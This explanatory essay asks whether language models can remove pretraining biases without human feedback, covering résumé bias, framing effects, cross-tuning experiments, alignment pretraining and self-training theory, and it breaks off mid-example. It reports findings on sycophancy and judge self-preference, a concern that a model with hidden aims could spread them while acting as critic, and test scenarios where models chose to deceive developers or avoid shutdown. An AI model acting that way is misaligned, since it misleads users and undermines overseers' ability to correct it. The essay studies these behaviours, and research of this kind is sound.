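# Whether Language Models Can Remove Biases Learned in Pretraining Without Human Feedback

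## The claim and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and they absorb its errors and biases along with its facts. One view is that a model cannot remove these by itself, because it would have to check its answers with the same learned patterns that produced them, so people must correct it. This view matters in practice because ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can rate thousands of answers overnight.

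Take a case from hiring. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini, in June 2024) write 34,560 résumés across 54 occupations, half under women's names and half under men's. Within the same occupation the women came out 1.6 years younger on average, with about eleven months less relevant experience. US Census data contain no systematic age gap between working women and working men, so the résumés were wrong about the world. The researchers then asked the same model to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, and rose faster for men, so older men ended up on top. (Young women scored above young men, so this was not a flat penalty on women.)

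Suppose someone asks that model to review its résumés and remove the bias. No single résumé contains a mistake, since many accountants are 34-year-old women. The bias exists only in the average over thousands of résumés, and the model's judgments of what makes a good résumé have a related bias. Could the model find and fix the bias on its own?

### How a model gets its habits

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a huge body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict each next word. The result is a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximation to the distribution of its training text, which "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant.

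Much of post-training uses feedback. With human feedback, people rate, compare or correct the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. With AI feedback, a model does the rating instead, and reinforcement learning on its ratings is called RLAIF. In Constitutional AI, an early version from the company Anthropic, people write down principles and a model compares answers against them. Kalai and colleagues list both RLHF and RLAIF among the methods that have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model output. That doesn't establish how much of the reduction is due to the model doing the rating and how much to the people who wrote its principles.

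### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. This error is random because it varies from one attempt to the next. The age gap in the résumés goes the same way each time, so it is a systematic bias.

The difference has a simple mathematical form. Suppose each numerical answer equals the right value plus a fixed lean *b* plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Average *n* answers, and the expected squared error is

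*b*² + σ²/*n*.

The noise term shrinks as *n* grows, but the lean stays the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a similar split on multiple-choice questions, where bias means a tendency to pick one particular wrong option and variance means picking inconsistently. They drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini for every question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, while bias did not change.

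So the easiest way for a model to check itself, answering many times and combining the results, does not help with the résumés. It helps only a little with the birthday, though the disagreement among answers does show that the model is guessing. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticises the way Hägele and colleagues divide up error on individual questions: if the model's most common answer is right, the method counts all remaining error as variance. A model that chose the same wrong option three times in ten could then register almost no bias. The algebra of averaging still holds, but a modest bias can be hard to notice when answers vary widely, as a 1.6-year difference is among applicants whose ages differ by decades.

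### What people call bias

Researchers use the word for several different faults, and a method that removes one may do nothing for another.

Some biases are false beliefs that are common in text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for misinformation that a model repeats because its training data contained it. An example is the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. The claim is common on the web, so a model that predicts web text well should predict it, and in a sense the error is a result of pretraining working as designed.

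Other biases resemble human errors in decision-making. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between two responses to a disease outbreak threatening 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save nobody. A second version described the first option as letting 400 people die for certain, which is the same outcome. Across four scenarios of this kind, all six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). People show the same framing effect. The effect may be disappearing in newer systems. The six models answered without reasoning first, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models, by Ge and colleagues,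 in which conversational models were sensitive to the wording and reasoning models were not.

Social stereotypes, like the one in the résumés, are the kind most people think of first.

Other biases appear when a model judges answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five strong reward models and found that they still had biases involving length, overconfidence, answer order, the style of particular models, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Developers also use ordinary language models as judge models, to score or compare answers. These often show self-preference, which means they rate their own answers above equally good answers by others. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) calls this a direct threat to any system that grades itself. Not all of these biases come from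 pretraining. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%, and traces the pattern to imbalances in the answers that human raters had chosen and rejected.

### Every bias needs a standard

*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) starts from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account of bias as "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". It sorts AI biases by the standard that a system breaks: accuracy about the world, equal treatment of people or cases, or an ideal way of reasoning. In the framing result, the system breaks only the standard of reasoning. Neither option in the outbreak scenario is correct, and the fault is that the system's choice changes when only the wording does. In the résumé example, the system breaks the standards of accuracy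 and equal treatment together.

These standards can also conflict. A common objection to research on bias is that most nurses are women, so a model that completes a sentence about a nurse's shift with "her" has picked the most likely word and is only reporting the world. The reply is that a person who doesn't know the nurse's sex shouldn't presume it, and an assistant talking about a real nurse is in the same position. The objection is right about predicting text, and the reply is right about how to talk about strangers. A developer can't use employment statistics, however good, to decide which standard to apply.

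Tests of models often don't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates such tests, which measure only association, from tests of fact (the world as it is) and tests of value (the world as it should be). Of the 37 fairness benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 32 treat groups as though differences between them should never matter, but sometimes they do. For example, the paper reports that Claude, asked about military fitness requirements, wrongly answered that they are the same for men and women. A correction that makes a model fairer by one of these benchmarks can therefore make it less accurate.

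The résumé case is therefore easy, because the age gap is wrong by the standards of both accuracy and equal treatment. When those standards conflict, "remove the bias" is an ambiguous instruction for a model or a person.

### The argument, premise by premise

With the terms in place, the case against unaided correction looks like this:

1. A model learns its tendencies from the text of its pretraining.
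2. It judges answers with the same tendencies that it uses to produce them.
3. Its judgments therefore share the errors of its answers.
4. So correcting a systematic bias takes an outside signal: information about right and wrong that the model did not produce.
5. People must give that signal.

Hardly anyone disputes that models learn tendencies from text, and the linguist Philip Resnik even argues that harmful bias follows from their design. The argument depends mainly on the step from shared tendencies to shared errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) states that when the generator and the evaluator share weights, their biases correlate. But correlated errors need not be identical, and the argument requires them to overlap a good deal.

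Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured some of that overlap. They had a model plant errors in good answers, such as changing a database command to delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to repair the answers, with and without a hint about the error. It later judged pairs of repaired and unrepaired answers written by a smaller model. It chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time on questions where it could make the repair unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the hint. The errors it couldn't repair unaided were therefore also harder for it to judge, but it still recognised most of the repairs. Planted errors are an imperfect stand-in for biases from pretraining, which may be much more natural to a model.

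Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why a system needs something from outside. If one family of models supplies the proposal, the target and the judgment, a rising score may mean only that the system agrees with itself more. With the résumés, a model could become perfectly consistent about the ages it gives to women and still have them wrong.

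### Why the last premise stands apart

None of the first four premises is about people. An outside signal could be a test suite that runs a program, a proof checker, a laboratory measurement, a retrieved document or, for the résumés, a census table. People compile the census, but they don't rate a model's outputs when they do, and the claim about human feedback concerns such ratings.

Zenil and colleagues agree that a system needs outside correction, but not that it must come from humans. In their view, the important thing is that the system keeps channels through which its current model "can be proved wrong". *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a paper on robots and driving systems, similarly observes that the language-model training loops that run reliably without a human have a judge the learning process cannot influence, such as a test suite, while loops with a learned judge stop improving within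 a few rounds. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal available, followed by tests and other results of running code, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence.

Another model could also provide an outside check, up to a point. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that trains on its own failures. Its developers had a separate, stronger model diagnose those failures, reasoning that a model diagnosing itself would reinforce its own errors. People still approve each new version. The second model's independence depends on how much its errors differ from the first model's, and both were probably trained on much of the same web text.

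One argument for human feedback is that many biases have no test suite. No program returns "fair" or "unfair" for a sentence about a nurse, so somebody has to pick the standard. But a person might pick the standard and leave a machine to rate thousands of answers against it. People also know things about their own needs that a model can't look up. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues took complaints from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues with the user's comment and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. Yet model-written "user feedback" also helped in the experiment with planted errors, because the model that wrote it had planted the errors and could point to them. Human raters also have biases of their own, as their taste for structured and wordy answers suggests.

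Part of the disagreement is about terms. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, call a system self-improving if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when it relies on teacher models or automatic checkers. Such a system can get the required outside signal without human feedback. For systematic bias, the first four premises rule out only self-correction in the strict sense, where a model revises its answers or behaviour by its own judgment alone.

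### How the dispute began

Early work on self-improvement relied on known correct answers. STaR, a method from 2022, had a model write out its reasoning and trained it on the attempts that reached the correct answer. Later that year, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* described a method that didn't need known answers. It asked a 540-billion-parameter model the same questions many times, kept the answers that most attempts agreed on, and trained the model on those. Accuracy rose by between 1.1% and 7.7% on six datasets. This technique is a form of self-training, which means changing a model's weights using answers or labels that the model produced itself.

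The 2023 LessWrong post *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* warned that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs could amplify its existing flaws. The post conceded that experiments on language models had so far found more benefit than harm. It pointed to older work on image classifiers, where Arazo and colleagues had shown in 2020 that naive training on a model's own labels can hurt accuracy, and that suitable precautions reduce the damage. Its worst case was a model with hidden aims that uses its role as critic to pass them on. The post suggested keeping people at the centre of the feedback process, which it admitted would be slower and sometimes less accurate, or at least letting models write critiques while a person makes the final judgment.

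Two papers from the same year seem to contradict each other but tested different things. Ganguli and colleagues reported that large models can reduce their own bias when told to, while Huang and colleagues reported that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. An instruction to avoid bias specifies which standard to apply, whereas a request to recheck a sum gives the model no information about the answer.

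Developers have since moved towards outside signals. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers in July 2026 and found that almost every recent system for revising answers gets its criticism from running code, retrieval, a detector or a solver, and that few papers now rely on the model's judgment alone. In most of this work, an automatic process supplies the signal and people audit the results.

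## Experiments that trace biases to pretraining

The argument's first premise is that a model learns its tendencies from its pretraining text. This is widely accepted for grammar and facts, but it needs to be tested for biases, which could also come from the post-training that a finished assistant has gone through. The source of a bias affects the remedy, because a developer can redo post-training fairly cheaply, whereas a bias from pretraining is present in every model built on the same base.

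### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses experiments to separate the effects of pretraining from those of finetuning. It measures 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment that psychologists have catalogued in people. Each test compares a model's answers to two prompts, one of which includes an irrelevant detail. In the test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of some testing equipment to give to a new protocol. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers is converted to a score from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the model leans the way people do, a negative score that it leans the opposite way, and a score near zero that it has no systematic lean.

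The experiment used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuning data are public. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's had used Flan, a set of more than a thousand language tasks rewritten as questions with single answers. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of some weights. Models that share a dataset should have similar bias scores if the biases come from fine-tuning data, whereas models that share a base should have similar scores if the biases come from pretraining.

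To compare the two groupings, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and computed a silhouette score. Take a model whose average distance to its own group is *a* and to the other group is *b*. Its silhouette is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that the grouping explains nothing. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. An algorithm that searched for two natural clusters, with no information about how anyone had trained the models, also reached 0.104.

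So the base model matters more than the fine-tuning data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance. For example, two runs of OLMo on the same data scored −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight.

The main experiment used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights. As a check, Itzhak and colleagues took six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned, three based on Llama2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.096, and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.014. This agrees with the main result but adds only a little evidence, because there are just ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible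 split would come up by chance one time in ten.

### One bias, before and after

Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 partly because fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. The clearest case is "belief valid", which concerns logically valid arguments and the pull of whether their conclusions are believable. These are the scores, with averages over three seeds in the last two columns:

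| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Developers' fine-tuned version | Retrained on its usual data | Retrained on the other model's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Training OLMo on Flan lowered its bias score to −0.23, close to its score after training on its own data. Flan had apparently given T5 a strong human-like bias, so if the bias came from Flan, OLMo's score should have risen. This is good evidence that OLMo's response to the training depends on the pretrained model.

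The T5 results are much weaker. Retraining on Flan, T5's usual data, gave a score of 0.10, far below the original 0.50, perhaps because of LoRA or because Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Retraining on Tulu-2 instead gave 0.08. The bias kept its direction after this swap, but there was little of it even before. For a bias with a thousand test cases, the researchers treat any score within 0.088 of zero as noise.

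In the first column, neither base model shows the bias, which is hard to explain if the bias comes from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues therefore assume a *latent* bias, a pattern that the model learns in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings out in its answers. They need some such assumption to explain why two base models that both score near zero respond differently when fine-tuned on the same data.

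But the two base models differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so either could explain the results. Architecture alone can produce some biases. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists it as a cause alongside pretraining text and human feedback, because the way these networks process a sequence can favour certain positions whatever the data. The near-zero bias scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that can barely answer multiple-choice questions will show little bias on them, whatever it has learned. On MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing earns 25%, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23.0%.

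### Newer models and other biases

OLMo-7B dates from 2024 and T5 from 2020, and both are much smaller than current assistants. In later experiments on newer but still small models, the results vary by type of bias.

Pretraining is clearly the source of social stereotypes in language models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed the OLMo 2 and Pythia models through copies saved during training. It measured which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills, and then stayed roughly level through post-training. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the pretraining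 text, which links the bias directly to that text. This correlation was absent at the start and appeared within 2,000 training steps. However, the test measures sentence probabilities, which pretraining adjusts directly, and post-training may change an assistant's answers more than it changes those probabilities.

Differences in values can also begin in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models. Given a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference remained when Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data. It also appeared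 in the pretrained models, so the bias could be measured before fine-tuning, a measurement the belief-valid scores lacked. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is an error, but the result matters for the claim about human feedback. Two developers can collect the same ratings from the same people and still end up with different correcting signals, because each reward model is built on a pretrained model.

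Other biases mostly appear after pretraining. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions: a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the model. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's answer with it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed the same pattern. In OLMo-2, the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% at the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example conversations.

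Gupta and colleagues also looked for a latent bias. They took the prompts on which a post-trained model had flipped or resisted, ran them through the base model, and tried to use its internal activity to distinguish the two groups. Because flipped questions might just be harder, they repeated the test with the cues removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cue improved the separation by only 0.01 to 0.09 in those four families. In the post-trained models, the corresponding signal beat chance by 0.20 to 0.31. So the base models contained a faint trace of the biases, which post-training strengthened and changed in form. This doesn't refute Itzhak and colleagues, because they studied different biases and a simple probe can miss things. But it does show that researchers can test for latent bias, and for these biases Gupta and colleagues found little.

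*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) likewise traces geopolitical bias (which side a model takes in international disputes) to post-training. Post-training can also reduce biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) notes that some intuitive errors in early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

The first premise is therefore true of some biases and largely false of others. The age gap in the résumés most resembles the social stereotypes, so pretraining is its most likely source. If post-training created a bias, such as deferring to a user's guess, a developer should look first at the post-training data, some of which people wrote or rated.

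### Does learned bias have to stay?

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) makes the stronger claim that harmful bias follows from the design of these models and that later adjustment cannot properly fix it. Resnik argues that the goal of pretraining is to predict human text, and that to do this well, a model has to learn much of the structure behind the text, including people's prejudices.

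Resnik gives three statements about nurses that are all statistically true in America today: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Being a healthcare worker is part of what the word means, and wearing blue is a harmless regularity. Wearing a dress is also a regularity, but it would be wrong to meet a man and a woman at a party and assume from it that the woman is the nurse. All three reach the model in the same form, as patterns of words that occur together, and Resnik concludes that the model has no basis for telling them apart.

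This is a good explanation of why models learn stereotypes, and the results from Yahia and colleagues fit it well. It is weaker as an argument that models can't learn the distinction, because pretraining text also contains people objecting to stereotypes and explaining why they are unfair, and a model has to predict that text too. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but he replies that describing it is different from using it, and that a model can give polite answers and still be biased. He also concedes that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinction, and puts the burden of proof on those who think models do encode it.

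His case against RLHF has several parts. The raters have biases of their own, and so do the developers who instruct them. Norms change. And RLHF includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which protects its useful knowledge but also protects its prejudices. The penalty can be made precise with a standard formula that Christian and colleagues set out. If the base model gives an answer *y* probability *p*(*y*), and the reward for it is *r*(*y*), the ideal result of RLHF gives it a probability proportional to

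*p*(*y*) · exp(β · *r*(*y*)),

where a smaller β means a stronger penalty. Suppose a base model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10%. To make them equally likely, the reward for "he" has to exceed the reward for "she" by ln(9)/β, or about 2.2/β. A strong penalty makes the required reward larger, but it is always finite. The penalty therefore makes a bias more expensive to remove without making removal impossible.

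The harder problem is that someone has to supply the right reward wherever the stereotype matters, and feedback covers only a sample of those situations. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place produces a bulge in another. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens, because his argument from the training objective can't settle it.

His argument is also awkward for defenders of human feedback to use, because he claims that the ratings of a small group replace one set of poorly understood biases with another. Anyone who fully accepts it has as much reason to doubt that human raters can correct models as to doubt that models can correct themselves.

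### Changing the pretraining text

Resnik assumes that developers train on a huge and largely unselected sample of human writing, and he acknowledges that training on selected text might change his conclusion. Several groups have tried changing the training text or adding labels to it.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained small models of 124 million weights while scoring the training text for offensive language, private information or badly formatted code. Their best method, conditional training, kept the bad text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. When they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker, the average toxicity score of its output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On private information, using the markers from the start brought the score down to 0.0013,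 against 0.0018 when they introduced the markers halfway through. The accompanying post suggests that models learn good behaviour more easily than they forget bad behaviour, but says the evidence for this is not strong.

Despite the title, no person rated the models' outputs during training. A classifier trained on human judgments scored toxicity. An automatic style checker scored the code by applying rules that people wrote, which requires no ratings.

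In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different trait in larger models, with 6.9 billion weights. They asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text is full of stories about AI systems behaving badly. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up roughly 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%.

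Tice and colleagues also held back 1,503 questions from other sources and wrote no documents for them. On those questions, the rate of bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. This makes it less likely that the 9% reflects something close to memorised answers, a concern because the synthetic documents described situations like those in the test questions. The advantage lasted after both models had identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model. The method lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The results are limited because the questions are simple two-way choices, the models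 are far behind current ones, and each condition had a single training run.

Removing text seems to be a less reliable way to reduce bias than adding or labelling it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models whose pretraining data differed in sources and quality filters, and most had similar stereotypes. Removing text from the forum site Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both of their tests, but it moved racial bias in opposite directions on the two. One quality filter raised the overall stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points on one body of text and lowered a score on the same test by 1.85 points on another. None of these datasets was designed to remove stereotypes, so a targeted one might still work, but the results show that "pretrain on better text" is not yet usable advice. None of these experiments tried to correct the bias in the résumés by adding text in which women's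 ages and experience match the census.

These experiments support the view that models need an outside signal, since somebody has to decide what the text should teach, but they count against the claim that the signal must be human feedback. In the work by Tice and colleagues, people decided which behaviour was good, and other language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote roughly 7.5 million documents to illustrate it.

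Letting models choose the text may have its own risk. Gupta and colleagues found only one family, Qwen2.5, in which a base model followed misleading cues as readily as a finished assistant. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may be the reason, though their comparison could not test it.

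## Mathematical results on models that train on their own output

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. Someone draws 25 independent answers and takes the majority. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(25, *k*) · 0.6^*k* · 0.4^(25−*k*), summed from *k* = 13 to 25,

which comes to about 85%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the two probabilities swap places and the answer is about 15%. This calculation comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that when each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's reliability rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. When each voter is right less than half the time, the majority approaches certainty of being wrong.

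Suppose the model is then trained on the majority answers until it always gives them. Its accuracy starts at 60% on four-fifths of the questions and, because of a bias from pretraining, at 40% on the rest. Training raises overall accuracy from 56% to 71% but lowers accuracy on the biased questions from 40% to 15%. Because the model's answers no longer vary, disagreement among them can't reveal these errors. Training on the majority removes random error but reinforces systematic error, so average accuracy can rise even as the biased answers get worse.

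The theorem requires independent votes, and one model's repeated answers to the same question are independent. But each answer has the same chance of being right, and a bias lowers that chance. With more than two options, the vote tends towards the model's most common answer, which can be right even if it comes up less than half the time. With very many options, voting improves accuracy little. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), a vote among 20 models' answers on 1,500 clinical cases, with over 100 possible diseases, beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points. Résumés are an extreme case because hardly any two are identical, so self-training on them needs another way to identify the answers a model favours.

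### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a general account that covers such cases. They start from a *self-reward*, which is any score that a model can compute for its own answers, such as the probability it assigns to an answer or the grade it gives when asked to judge. Sharpening is any process that shifts a model towards answers with a higher self-reward. A perfectly sharpened model always responds to a prompt *x* with

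*y*\*(*x*) = arg max over *y* of *r*_self(*y* | *x*),

the answer *y* that has the highest self-reward. Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most likely answer with probability at least 1 − δ.

Training a model on its own likeliest answers can improve it, even though it already contains the probabilities, because a model writes one word at a time and choosing the likeliest next word at each step doesn't always produce the likeliest whole answer. Finding that answer can be extremely hard to compute, but calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy. A developer can therefore draw many answers, keep the most probable one and train the model to produce it directly. Huang and colleagues tested the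 selection step with 50 answers per question, on seven models and six tasks, and it often beat choosing the likeliest word at each step. When the small model Phi-3.5-Mini answered maths problems, its correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than its wrong ones, so selecting likely answers favoured correct ones.

Sharpening also requires that the favoured answers already have enough probability. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/*p*(*y*\*), where *p*(*y*\*) is the base model's probability for its top answer. If that probability is 1 in 200, a developer needs about 200 draws to see the answer once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws and scores answers needs a number of draws at least proportional to this coefficient. (A variant that deliberately explores unlikely answers can get by with fewer,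 under further assumptions.)

However, the "top answer" in this theorem is the one the model rates highest, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is correct. Huang and colleagues assume that self-reward correlates with quality, a hypothesis supported by earlier successes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with rewards based on majority votes or on measures of a model's confidence, and finds that all of these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. With majority votes, training converges on the answer that had the majority at the start. Sharpening helps where the model's initial confidence matches correctness, but magnifies its errors where it doesn't.

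The formula for RLHF in the previous section shows the effect on a stereotype, using the same base model that wrote "she" for a nurse 90% of the time. If the model's own log-probability takes the place of the raters' reward, the ideal result of training becomes

*p*(*y*) · exp(β · log *p*(*y*)) = *p*(*y*)^(1+β).

With β = 1, training squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to one. The odds of "she" rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1 after one round and 6,561 to 1 after a second, even though neither round adds any information about nurses.

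### How far the improvement can go

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to predict where this kind of training levels off. They treat one model as both a solver and a verifier. As solver, the model answers a question directly. As verifier, it generates several answers, grades them, discards those with low grades and picks the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per word. Training teaches the solver to produce the verifier's picks, so the solver can improve only while those picks are better than its ordinary answers.

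Let *S* be the average uncertainty of the solver's answers and *V* that of the verifier's picks, where uncertainty is the negative log-probability that the model gives to an answer. Lower values count as better. The equations are

d*S*/d*t* = −α₁*E*, d*V*/d*t* = −α₂*E*, with *E* ≈ *k*(*S* − *V* − *g*).

Here *t* is training time, α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which the two roles improve (α₁ is the larger), *k* is a constant, and *g* is a leftover gap at which progress stops. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit. From starting values *S*₀ and *V*₀, the solver ends at

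*S*∞ = *S*₀ − [α₁/(α₁ − α₂)] · (*S*₀ − *V*₀ − *g*).

For example, suppose *S*₀ is 1.0, *V*₀ is 0.8, the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier, and the gap between them closes completely. Both then end at 0.6, however long training continues. The initial gap and the two rates determine the total improvement.

The curves closely fit the uncertainty of the small model Phi-4-mini over ten rounds of training, with R² above 0.9. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed the form of the equations from physics and didn't derive it from how networks learn. Many processes that level off would fit such a curve. For biases, the bigger limitation is that *S* and *V* measure the model's own uncertainty. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell on their maths problems, but uncertainty can also fall because the model has become surer of a stereotype.

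A gap between solver and verifier can even make a bias worse. Because ChatGPT scored older men's résumés highest, training it on its top-scoring résumés could widen the age gap.

Outside data enters the equations by improving the verifier. In each round, the developer replaces some of the model's picks with better answers from elsewhere, which divides *V* by 1 + γη, where η is the share of the outside data used in that round and γ reflects how much better it is. This reopens the gap. The predicted end point depends on the total amount of outside data and hardly at all on when it arrives. Sun and colleagues tested this with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, on the school-level maths problems of GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH. The last row averages three schedules for adding the data:

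| Accuracy on training problems | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30.3% | 73.4% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| After self-training | 45.1% | 88.5% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| With outside answers added | 46.2% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 87.9% |

Timing made a difference of at most 2.2 points, as predicted. The outside answers added little, and they slightly hurt performance on one of the four tests. They helped most on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.5%, well above the smaller models. On GSM8K it scored 91.2%, not much higher than the smaller models had scored alone. So an outside signal helps to the extent that it is right where the model is wrong. In this experiment, the signal came from another model.

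### Many rounds: amplification and stability

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model repeatedly learns from its own output. It uses iterated learning, a theory that cognitive scientists developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the examples it sees with a prior, which is its leaning before seeing them. For a language model, the prior comes mainly from pretraining.

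Suppose a model is inventing acronyms and might have either of two habits. With one habit, 70% of its acronyms spell common words, and with the other only 30% do. Its prior favours the common-word habit by 4 to 1. Each generation then works like this:

1. The model reads three acronyms by its predecessor. Each common word multiplies the odds for the common-word habit by 7/3, and each rare one divides them by 7/3.
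2. It multiplies the result by its prior odds of 4 to 1.
3. It adopts the habit that now has the better odds and writes three acronyms for its successor.

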